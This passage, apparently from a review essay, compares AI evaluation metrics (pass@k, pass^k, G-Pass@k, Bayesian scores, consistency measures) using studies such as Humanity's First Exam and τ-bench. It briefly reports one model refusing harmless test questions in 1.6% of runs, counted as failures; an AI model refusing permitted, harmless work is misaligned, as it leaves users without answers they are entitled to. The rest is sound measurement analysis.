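On hard questions, real systems can be close to that ceiling. *CurveShift* (2026) found that older models solved 3.8% of a set of hard items per attempt and only 7.0% within ten attempts. A simulation that treated the attempts as independent predicted 19.6%. Newer models solved 27.6% in one attempt, so retries could not make up for the older models' lack of ability.

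### Lucky guesses

Someone who picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, the score approaches the share of questions on which the system has any chance of success, however small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, because larger values reward repeated guessing and blur the differences between models.

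Luck matters less when answers are hard to guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which a small Llama model reached the listed answer to a school mathematics problem, and they found the reasoning sound in 96. Even on problems the model solved less than 10% of the time, the reasoning was sound in 11 of 15 solutions, and three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

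An unreliable grader can also pass wrong answers. If a grader accepts 1% of wrong answers at random, a system that submits 100 wrong answers has a 63% chance of passing. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in their software repair test had test suites that could give different verdicts on the same solution. Removing those problems made little difference to their results, but the risk grows with the number of attempts.

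### When nobody can check the answers

The most important practical objection is that pass@k assumes someone can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose among 100 attempts. When they instead chose the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%, which is only about a sixth of the improvement achieved with the tests.

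More attempts don't necessarily lead to a better final answer, because a correct attempt still has to be selected. On competition mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised a Llama model's pass@k from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of their best method for choosing a final answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. One of the methods they tried was a majority vote, which cannot select a correct answer that appears only a few times in thousands of attempts. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports the same problem in models that locate the right place to click on a screen. Perfect selection among eight attempts would have raised their accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 points, but the selection method it tested changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points.

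Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues stress that, unlike an attack, a defence can't be confirmed by seeing it work once, since a patch can block one exploit and leave a variant open. A company that ran Claude Opus 5.5 four times on its own software would have four patches and no hidden verifier to choose among them, so the CWE-bench score of 79.2% is an upper limit for that company.

The older design by Kulal and colleagues partly avoids the problem. Their system could use only the public tests to choose a program, and it failed if the chosen program did not pass the hidden tests. An evaluator today can likewise let the system choose using whatever checks its users will have, then grade only the chosen answer.

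### Unstable rankings

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k gives unstable rankings when runs are limited, and recommends replacing it. According to its project page, the work began when the researchers ranked 11 models after eight runs and a ninth run changed the order. The order changed again at 16 runs.

Their alternative, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each success rate is before any runs, and updates it with the results to give a posterior. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which can cover several outcomes at once, such as correct, partly correct and refused. In its uniform version, every combination of outcome probabilities is equally plausible at the start. The update then amounts to giving each outcome a count of one, adding the observed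 counts and dividing by the total. With two outcomes and c successes in n runs,

posterior mean = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

Three successes in ten runs give 4/12, or 0.333, and no successes give 1/12 rather than 0. A test's score is the average of these means over its questions. An evaluator who gives partial credit can weight the outcomes accordingly.

The posterior also gives a measure of uncertainty without simulation. If m is the posterior mean for a question, its variance is m × (1 − m) / (n + 3). Averaging these variances, dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the uncertainty of the whole score. An evaluator can use this to compute a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior and the data. Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. The intervals account for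 run noise but not question noise.

With a uniform prior and equal numbers of runs, this method always ranks models in the same order as the average success rate, but the prior changes the scores. Suppose an evaluator runs System B ten times on each of 100 questions, of which it solves 80. The posterior mean is 75%, with a 95% credible interval from about 73.5% to 76.5%, which excludes the true value of 80%. This happens because the uniform prior treats a success rate of 0.5 as being as plausible as 0 or 1, which pulls the estimate for every question towards the middle. Bayesian models that learn the prior from the whole test can reduce this pull. Hariri and colleagues also show how to rescale the uncertainty to fit the ordinary average, which gives 80% with an interval from about 78% to 82%.

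They tested the methods on four sets of competition mathematics problems: the American AIME from 2024 and 2025, the 2025 HMMT, run by students at Harvard and MIT, and the 2025 BrUMO, run by students at Brown University. They ran each model 80 times per problem and used the ranking by average success rate over all 80 runs as the reference. By resampling the runs, they measured how many it took for a ranking of 11 models to match the reference and stay there. On HMMT, ranking by average success rate took 44.2 runs and the best version of pass@k took 69.5. On BrUMO, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2024, the ranking by average settled but the pass@k ranking often did not. On AIME 2025, even the ranking by average failed to settle within 80 runs according to the main text, but it converged according to a figure caption. With 20 models, no test produced a stable ranking in the worst cases.

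These results are strong evidence against ranking models on a few runs of a small test. They are weaker evidence against pass@k, because the reference ranking was also based on the average, and the average naturally approaches its own long-run order fastest. Pass@k measures something else and may never reach that order. For example, Systems A and B tie on the average, but no number of runs would make them tie on pass@5. A fairer test would check how quickly pass@k rankings settle on the order that pass@k gives after many runs.

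### Two metrics for two purposes

A defender of pass@k can therefore agree that models should be ranked by their averages when users get one attempt, and still need pass@k when users get several. The choice of metric can change which system ranks first. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) ran different scaffolds 128 times on each of 300 questions, and the scaffold with the highest estimated pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128. Measuring the average more precisely would not have revealed this.

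Even for a single model, the best settings can depend on the metric. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training can also move pass@1 and pass@256 in opposite directions, and recommends reporting the whole pass@k curve.

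A reader of that curve should look at the number of attempts a user can afford to make and check.

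## The case for counting only success on every attempt

A company that lets an agent change customers' flight bookings without supervision cannot pick the best of ten attempts. Each customer talks to the agent once, nobody checks the result, and a wrong booking stands until someone complains. For systems like this, some evaluators count only success on every attempt. Their metric is pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs of a question succeed, averaged over the questions. If a system's success rate on a question is p, then for that question

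pass^k = p^k

System A's pass^5 is 33%, which is its chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row (0.8^5). System B's pass^5 is 80%, because it answers 80% of the questions correctly every time. Pass^5 therefore ranks System B higher, the reverse of the pass@5 ranking.

### How errors compound

The usual argument for such a strict standard is that small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 82% of the time, if the steps fail independently and the agent can't recover from a mistake.

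| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

Assuming that every mistake is final is often too harsh, since agents can notice and repair some of their errors. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs half of its errors, its rate rises to 99.5%, and it completes the 20-step task 90% of the time.

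Compounding is a good reason to want very high accuracy, but it doesn't by itself favour pass^k over the average, because pass^k repeats the same question, whereas the steps of a task differ. Suppose a job consists of five questions drawn at random from a large pool. System A gets all five right 33% of the time. So does System B, because each question has a one-in-five chance of being one it cannot answer. Tests of agents also usually grade whole tasks, so an average success rate already includes the errors that build up over the steps.

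The two systems differ only when they get the same question more than once. If a company runs the same payroll job every day for 30 days, System A has a 0.1% chance of getting through the month without an error. System B has an 80% chance, because it either always handles that job correctly or never does. The case for pass^k therefore applies to repeated tasks, such as a job that runs every day or a request that thousands of customers make.

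### The test that introduced the metric

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer service agents. The test has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with hidden instructions, for example to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent has to follow a written company policy and use tools to look up and change records. At the end, a program checks whether the database matches the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

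The simulated customer words the request differently in each run, so pass^k here measures whether an agent can handle the same request in different conversations. GPT-4o, the best model in the study, succeeded on 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had a 61% chance on every task, like System A, and 61% if it had resembled System B. GPT-4o was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

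In the shop tasks, errors also add up within a run. Tasks that required more changes to the database were harder, and the agent sometimes completed only part of a request. One customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

GPT-4o is long out of date, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists two of the test's successors, τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, as legacy evaluations. But pass^k is still in use. *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train agents that use tools, measures success with it on the original tasks and on an extension that adds customers with different personas. Yao and colleagues, however, compared agents mainly by average success rate and used pass^k to show how consistent the agents were.

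### Estimating pass^k

The estimator is the counterpart of the one for pass@k. If c of a question's n runs succeed, C(c, k) of the C(n, k) ways to pick k runs contain only successes, so

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is 56/252, or 0.222. Estimating p as 8/10 and raising it to the fifth power gives 0.328, which is almost 50% higher.

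The same shortcut that made pass@k too low makes pass^k too high, so an inconsistent system looks more dependable than it is. System A, with a true success rate of 0.8, will sometimes succeed nine or ten times out of ten, and taking the fifth power raises the score for those lucky results more than it lowers the score for unlucky ones. Over many sets of ten runs, the shortcut averages 0.406, while the estimator averages the true value of 0.328.

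### Consistent failure

Among all systems with an average success rate of 80%, System A has the lowest possible pass^5 and System B has the highest, because for a given average, pass^k rises as failures concentrate on the same questions.

That preference is questionable from the customers' point of view. The fifth of customers whose requests System B cannot handle will never get what they need, however often they try, while System A serves everyone eventually, after 1.25 attempts on average. If a developer improved System B so that it succeeded half the time on the questions it now always fails, its average would rise from 80% to 90%, but its pass^5 would rise only to 80.6%. A company that sends all those requests to its staff might agree that the improvement is worth almost nothing, because it would still have to send them, but customers with nobody else to ask would disagree.

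The choice of metric also matters for real systems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra nearly tied on pass@4 in CWE-bench, but GPT-6 Astra's pass^4 was 55% and DeepSeek's was 37%. Pass^4 is much more relevant than pass@4 to someone who will install a patch without being able to test it.

A low pass^k can mean that a system is inconsistent or simply that it is weak. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer service tasks to Southeast Asian languages, tries to separate the two by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. System A scores 0.64 on this ratio and System B scores 1. The separation is incomplete, because a version of System A that succeeded 95% of the time on every question would score 0.90, so greater ability still raises the ratio. The ratio also needs to appear next to the average, since a system that always solves one question in ten and always fails the other nine would score a perfect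 1. (Princeton researchers treat consistency as a measure of its own.)

### Requiring most attempts to succeed

Evaluators don't have to choose between one success and all successes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a set share of k runs succeed. When the required share is so low that one success is enough, G-Pass@k equals pass@k. When it is 100%, it equals pass^k. Five runs of each question give these results for the two invented systems:

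| Successes required in five runs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| At least 2 | 99.3% | 80% |
| At least 3 | 94.2% | 80% |
| At least 4 | 73.7% | 80% |
| All 5 (pass^5) | 32.8% | 80% |

System A is better if the user needs three successes in five runs, and System B is better if the user needs four. Three in five is a useful threshold because a majority vote selects the correct answer when more than half of the runs give it. A user who runs System A five times and takes a vote would therefore get at least 94.2% accuracy without checking any answers.

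Rankings of real models can also reverse as the requirement rises. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* includes one set of results for 2024 models with 16 runs per problem. GPT-4o had a 25.5% chance of at least one success, and Llama 3.3 70B had 13.6%. For success in at least half of the runs, GPT-4o's chance was 0.1% and Llama's was 6.7%. The comparison is fragile, though. The models' scores at temperature zero were all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the set had only 15 problems. If so, Llama's 6.7% would amount to a single problem that it solved fairly steadily.

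### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind applied a stricter version of pass^k to questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of ever harder problems hide how often models get simple ones wrong. Their test has 544 questions, 58% of which include an image. In one, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and in another it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

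The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or the layout of the picture. The variants require the same skill, though the answer may differ. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on every question, without search or other tools.

Their main metric, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 successes. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of successes in six runs of the four questions, a family's score is

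C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15

where 15 is the number of ways to pick four runs out of six. The model's score is the average over the 136 families. A family counts as 1 if all 24 runs succeed. A single failure cuts that to 1/3, a second failure on the same question cuts it to 1/15, and a third cuts it to zero.

The table shows the top five models and three others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
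|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

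The top five average 85.8% on family pass^4. All five score 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in 16 runs spread over the family. Small differences in pass@1 become large ones on family pass^4. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on pass@1 and by 29.4 points on family pass^4.

Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, and conclude from it that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. The gap is weak evidence for this. A model might always solve three of the four questions in a family and never solve the fourth. It would get full marks on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4, although it behaves identically in every run. System B, which is perfectly consistent from run to run, would have a gap of 59 points if its failures fell on random questions.

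GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this pattern. On single questions, its pass@4 is only 0.4 points above its pass^4, so nearly all its failures are on questions it gets wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it solved in only some.

The variants offer better support for the conclusion. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model solved three of the four questions in every run. A model that lacked the skill altogether should fail most of them. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. The models seem to have the general skill but fail when particular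 details change, and more attempts at the same question would often not help.

### Where the models failed

Kelly and colleagues used a model to sort the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families of text questions but only 64% to 89% on those with images. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a changed detail and answered the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise.

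Longer reasoning helped some models a lot, mostly on text. When Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. Its family pass@4 was 100% at both settings, so a metric that counted any success would not have shown the improvement.

People find these questions easy but still make mistakes. Four people answered each original question without tools, and they got 90.8% right on the questions that made the final test. At that rate, if mistakes were random, a person would have only about a one-in-five chance of getting 16 answers right in a row. Nobody measured how people do on the variants or on repeated attempts. The larger difference between people and models is in where they make mistakes. People did best on images and worst on mathematics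 and rule-following, while the models did the reverse. A user who judges difficulty by their own experience will therefore often trust a model on the questions where it is weakest.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

The scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if it produced at least one failure when five models each tried it four times. A question that each model fails 5% of the time had a 64% chance of passing this filter, while one that each model fails 0.1% of the time had a 2% chance. The filter therefore removed most questions that models almost never get wrong.

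The variants went through a similar filter with seven models. The original questions also needed "shock value", meaning that failing them would look absurd for such a capable system. When the team cut each family from five questions to four, it dropped a variant with a suspected flaw if there was one, and otherwise the redundant variant that models passed most often.

Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the test targets blind spots and is not a uniform sample of everyday questions. They note that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they could not have picked questions to defeat those models. But new models often share the weaknesses of their predecessors, and a filter based on older models from the same three companies will tend to select questions that expose those weaknesses. The test works well for tracking whether known blind spots disappear.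 A company that wants to know how often a model will fail on the company's own simple requests needs a sample of those requests.

### Choosing k

The most obvious objection to pass^k is that k is arbitrary and has a huge effect on the score. System A's score falls from 80% when k is 1 to 33% when it is 5, 11% when it is 10 and 1% when it is 20, although the system does not change. As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of questions on which the system never fails, which no finite number of runs can establish. Published values of k also differ. SEATauBench uses 3, Humanity's First Exam uses 4, and Yao and colleagues reported results up to 8. Scores computed with different values of k are not comparable even if the questions are equally hard.

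The dependence on k does little harm when the intended use determines k. A company that audits an agent after every 20 runs of the same job can set k to 20 and calculate the success rate it needs. For a pass^20 of 90%, a system with the same success rate on every question must succeed in 99.5% of runs. Evaluators without a particular use in mind can publish the whole curve of pass^k against k, as Yao and colleagues did.

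Another way to demand reliability is to fix the required success rate and measure how difficult a task the system can handle at that rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this with time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agents' success rate to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter time at which that rate is 80%.

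The gap between the two horizons reflects how errors build up. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes. The fitted curve for a real agent can be steeper or flatter than this, but a buyer who needs 99% reliability should expect the agent to handle only much shorter tasks than its 50% horizon suggests.

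A time horizon removes the need to choose k, but not the need to choose a success rate. It is also a kind of average, so if Systems A and B each succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, both have an 80% horizon of three hours, even though one fails at random and the other always fails on the same tasks. A company that repeats one task every day would still need pass^k or a long series of runs on that task.

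### Flawed tests and noisy estimates

Pass^k is unusually sensitive to mistakes in the test. If the answer key is wrong for 1% of the questions, a perfect system can score at most 99% on both pass^k and the average. But ambiguous questions and erratic graders lower pass^k more than they lower the average. For example, if an instruction has two reasonable readings and a perfect system picks the intended one half the time, its expected score on that question is 50% under the average and about 3% under pass^5.

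Graders that reject correct answers at random have a similar effect. A grader that wrongly rejected 1% of correct answers would lower a perfect model's average by one point but its family pass^4 by 15, because each family requires 16 acceptances. In Humanity's First Exam, a check by another model flagged about 0.3% of all runs as possibly correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Random errors at that rate would lower a perfect model's family pass^4 by nearly five points.

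Pass^k also magnifies the effect of a strict definition of success. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in several everyday fields, passes a conversation only if the agent makes every tool call in the reference solution, with the right parameters and outputs. An agent that reaches the customer's goal by a shorter route can fail, and under pass^k an agent that fails this way once gets no credit for the question.

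Kelly and colleagues count refusals on Humanity's First Exam as failures because the questions are harmless, and a user who leaves a system unattended would probably agree. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points.

It is best to look for flawed questions before using the metric. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with one model and inspected every task with a low success rate. Even so, 4 of the 40 failures they later examined came from faulty instructions, which they then corrected.

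Estimates of pass^k are also noisier than average success rates, especially when k is close to the number of runs. With five runs and k = 5, each question contributes either 0 or 1. On a test of 100 questions, System A's pass^5 has a standard error of 4.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for its average success rate from the same runs. Running each question ten times reduces the standard error of pass^5 to 2.9 points. Splitting the ten runs into two batches of five and averaging their scores would give a standard error of 3.3 points. The estimator is more precise because it uses all 252 ways of picking five runs from ten.

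More runs would not remove question noise. Humanity's First Exam has only 136 families, and a few failures can change a family's score completely. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Sol is ±1.5 points on pass@1 and ±5.2 points on family pass^4. Sol, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra are within 3.5 points of each other on family pass^4, so their order could easily be due to chance. A paired comparison of their scores on each family might separate them.

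## The case for several measures instead of one average

The average success rate, pass@k and pass^k each reduce a whole test to one number. Some evaluators think no single number is enough, because systems with the same score can fail on different questions and for different reasons. Many of these differences show up in the results on individual questions, which can change even when the overall score barely moves.

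### Stable totals and unstable questions

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of programming agents with 16 scenarios. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, first as neutral and then as irritable, which makes 32 tasks. The overall score, from 0 to 100, averages five ratings by another model with the share of tasks that pass a set of automatic checks.

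To measure run noise, they ran one agent, based on the model GLM-5.1, five times. The index averaged 67.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. The automatic checks on individual tasks were far less steady:

| Runs passed, out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others, though Podivilov and colleagues describe the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points". Most of these changes cancel out, so they are hard to see in the index. If the tasks vary independently, these counts imply that the number passed has a standard deviation of about two tasks, or six percentage points. The pass/fail checks make up a sixth of the index, so this variation moves it by about one point.

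The variation was more concentrated in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026), which tests whether language models can write valid input for particle physics software. Ten models attempted each of 28 tasks five times. All five runs had the same outcome in 231 of the 280 combinations of model and task, so the other 49 (17.5%) produced all the variation in the pass counts. Gupta and colleagues found that a similar share of questions, 18.5%, had variable results in their documentation system.

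There is evidently no typical share of unstable questions. One reason may be task length, since a physics task takes a single response while an *AgentLens* task is a whole working session with a user. Singh and Vempati also tested only models they could run on their own workstation.

### Different wordings of one question

Repeated runs use the same input, but real users word the same request in many ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. A model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic filters removed any that seemed to change the meaning. People checked about 1,250 of the question pairs and judged that both questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the test.

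The study defines three kinds of accuracy over all the wordings of a question. Expected accuracy is the average share of wordings that a model answers correctly. Strict accuracy counts a question as correct only if the model answers every wording correctly, and any-wording accuracy counts it as correct if the model answers at least one correctly. They correspond, in that order, to the average success rate, pass^k and pass@k, with wordings in place of runs.

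Expected accuracy was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, but verdicts on individual questions changed much more. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original questions and 52.7% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common verdict across wordings. That verdict differed from the one on the original wording for 16.5% of the questions, and verdicts on different wordings conflicted for 31%. Across all models and tests, these figures reached 23% and 47%.

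Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no answer, because graders on the factual tests could also mark a question as "not attempted". On SimpleQA, the other factual test, GPT-3.5 had 9.1% right on the original wording and 6.8% right by the most common verdict, so at most 15.9% of questions can have changed to or from a correct answer. The reported rate of change was 21.8%, which means that more than a quarter of the changes did not involve a correct answer.

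Random variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording. System A has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, regardless of wording. If an evaluator ran it once on each of five wordings of a question, the system would get all five right only 33% of the time, so its strict accuracy would be far below its 80% average. Faghih and colleagues turned off random sampling, which reduces this problem, but earlier studies found that outputs can still vary at temperature zero. An evaluator needs to run each wording several times to separate the two effects.

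### When every subgroup contradicts the total

An overall score can also rank systems wrongly, even with no noise. Suppose a company's old support system has handled mostly billing questions, which are easy, and its new one mostly technical questions, which are hard.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Technical questions | 120 of 200 (60%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
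| All questions | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 750 of 1,000 (75%) |

The old system leads by nine points overall, but the new one is better at both kinds of question. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Error bars don't reveal the problem, because the nine-point gap is about five times its standard error. Comparing the systems on the same mix of questions removes the reversal. With equal numbers of each kind, the old system would score 75% and the new one 82.5%.

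The reversal cannot happen when both systems answer the same questions with the same weights, but it can when a leaderboard leaves out some questions for some systems, as *SaaS-Bench* does. Models that cannot read images take only its 74 text tasks, while the others also take 32 tasks with images or documents. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 23.1 on the text tasks, 45.5 on the rest and 29.9 overall. A text-only model that scored 25 would rank below Qwen on the leaderboard, although its average on the 74 text tasks would be higher.

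### Random and systematic errors

Knowing which questions a system fails is more useful if the evaluator also knows whether it fails them every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two cases with a standard identity from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures systematic error, the distance between a system's average behaviour and the correct answer. Variance measures random error, the spread of individual runs around that average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

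The arithmetic is simple for a question with right-or-wrong scoring. If the success rate is p, the average score is p and the correct score is 1, so bias² is (1 − p)². The variance is p × (1 − p), as before, and the two add up to 1 − p, the failure rate. Averaging over questions gives these results for the two invented systems:

| | Failure rate | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
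|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| System B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |

With this kind of scoring, the variance in the last column is (1 − p) × p, the chance that one run fails and the next succeeds. Dividing it by the chance of failure gives the probability that a retry will fix a failure, which is 80% for System A and zero for System B. For the agent in *AgentLens*, the task counts imply that a second attempt at a failed task would pass about 47% of the time.

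Making more attempts or combining them can reduce random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. They then averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option across groups of up to 32 answers. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, while the bias stayed the same. Systematic errors need a different remedy, such as better training, clearer instructions or having a person answer those questions.

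Combining answers has limits even when errors are random. If a system is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a majority vote over five runs is right only 32% of the time. An agent that acts in the world also often can't take back its first attempt, so a vote on whether to pay a refund, for example, has to happen before the agent pays it.

Hägele and colleagues used the method to study how more capable AI systems will fail. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 runs per question, and found that the random share of error grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder questions, so they also split the runs of each question at the median length. The longer runs had a larger random share, although accuracy was about the same in both halves. Within the Qwen3 family,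 larger models had a smaller random share on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose with model size. They conclude that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics object that a share is a poor measure of how large or dangerous the errors are. RobertM points out in a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that simple definitions and measured trends predict future systems' behavior better than thought experiments do.

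The critics have the stronger argument when it comes to choosing a metric. When a system's success rate is the same on every question, as System A's is, the random share of its error equals that success rate. If System A improved from 80% to 95%, its random share would also rise from 80% to 95%, while the variance itself fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Because the share can rise simply when a system improves, it needs to be reported with the total error. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the random part mixes errors with different causes and different fixes. A developer can infer from a large random share that a retry may help, but can't use it to identify what to repair.

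### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The most developed proposal for replacing the single average comes from Princeton University. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where certification covers much more than average performance. It divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

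| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and other resource use vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
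| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
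| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency starts from the run-to-run variance of each task, p × (1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when a system succeeds half the time. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × p × (1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. System A scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. System B scores 1, because p is either 0 or 1 on every question. The metric can also be read as a rate of agreement. Two runs of System A on the same question have the same outcome 68% of the time, and the formula rescales this so that 50% agreement becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1.

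With few runs, the estimate is too high. Rabanser and colleagues calculate the score from the success rate observed in five runs, and five runs of an erratic system will sometimes agree by luck. On average, System A would score 0.49 instead of 0.36, and a system that succeeds half the time on every task would score 0.20 instead of 0. Multiplying the observed variance by 5/4 removes this error. System B's score is correct with or without the correction, so the uncorrected formula makes the two systems look more alike than they are.

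Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but treat safety as a separate condition that a system has to meet. Their reason is that severe violations are too rare to show up in an average. They give the example of a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. On their scale, this system would score 0.99 for safety. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, preventing every catastrophe would raise that score by only 0.0025.

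### Reliability over 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 of the airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them.

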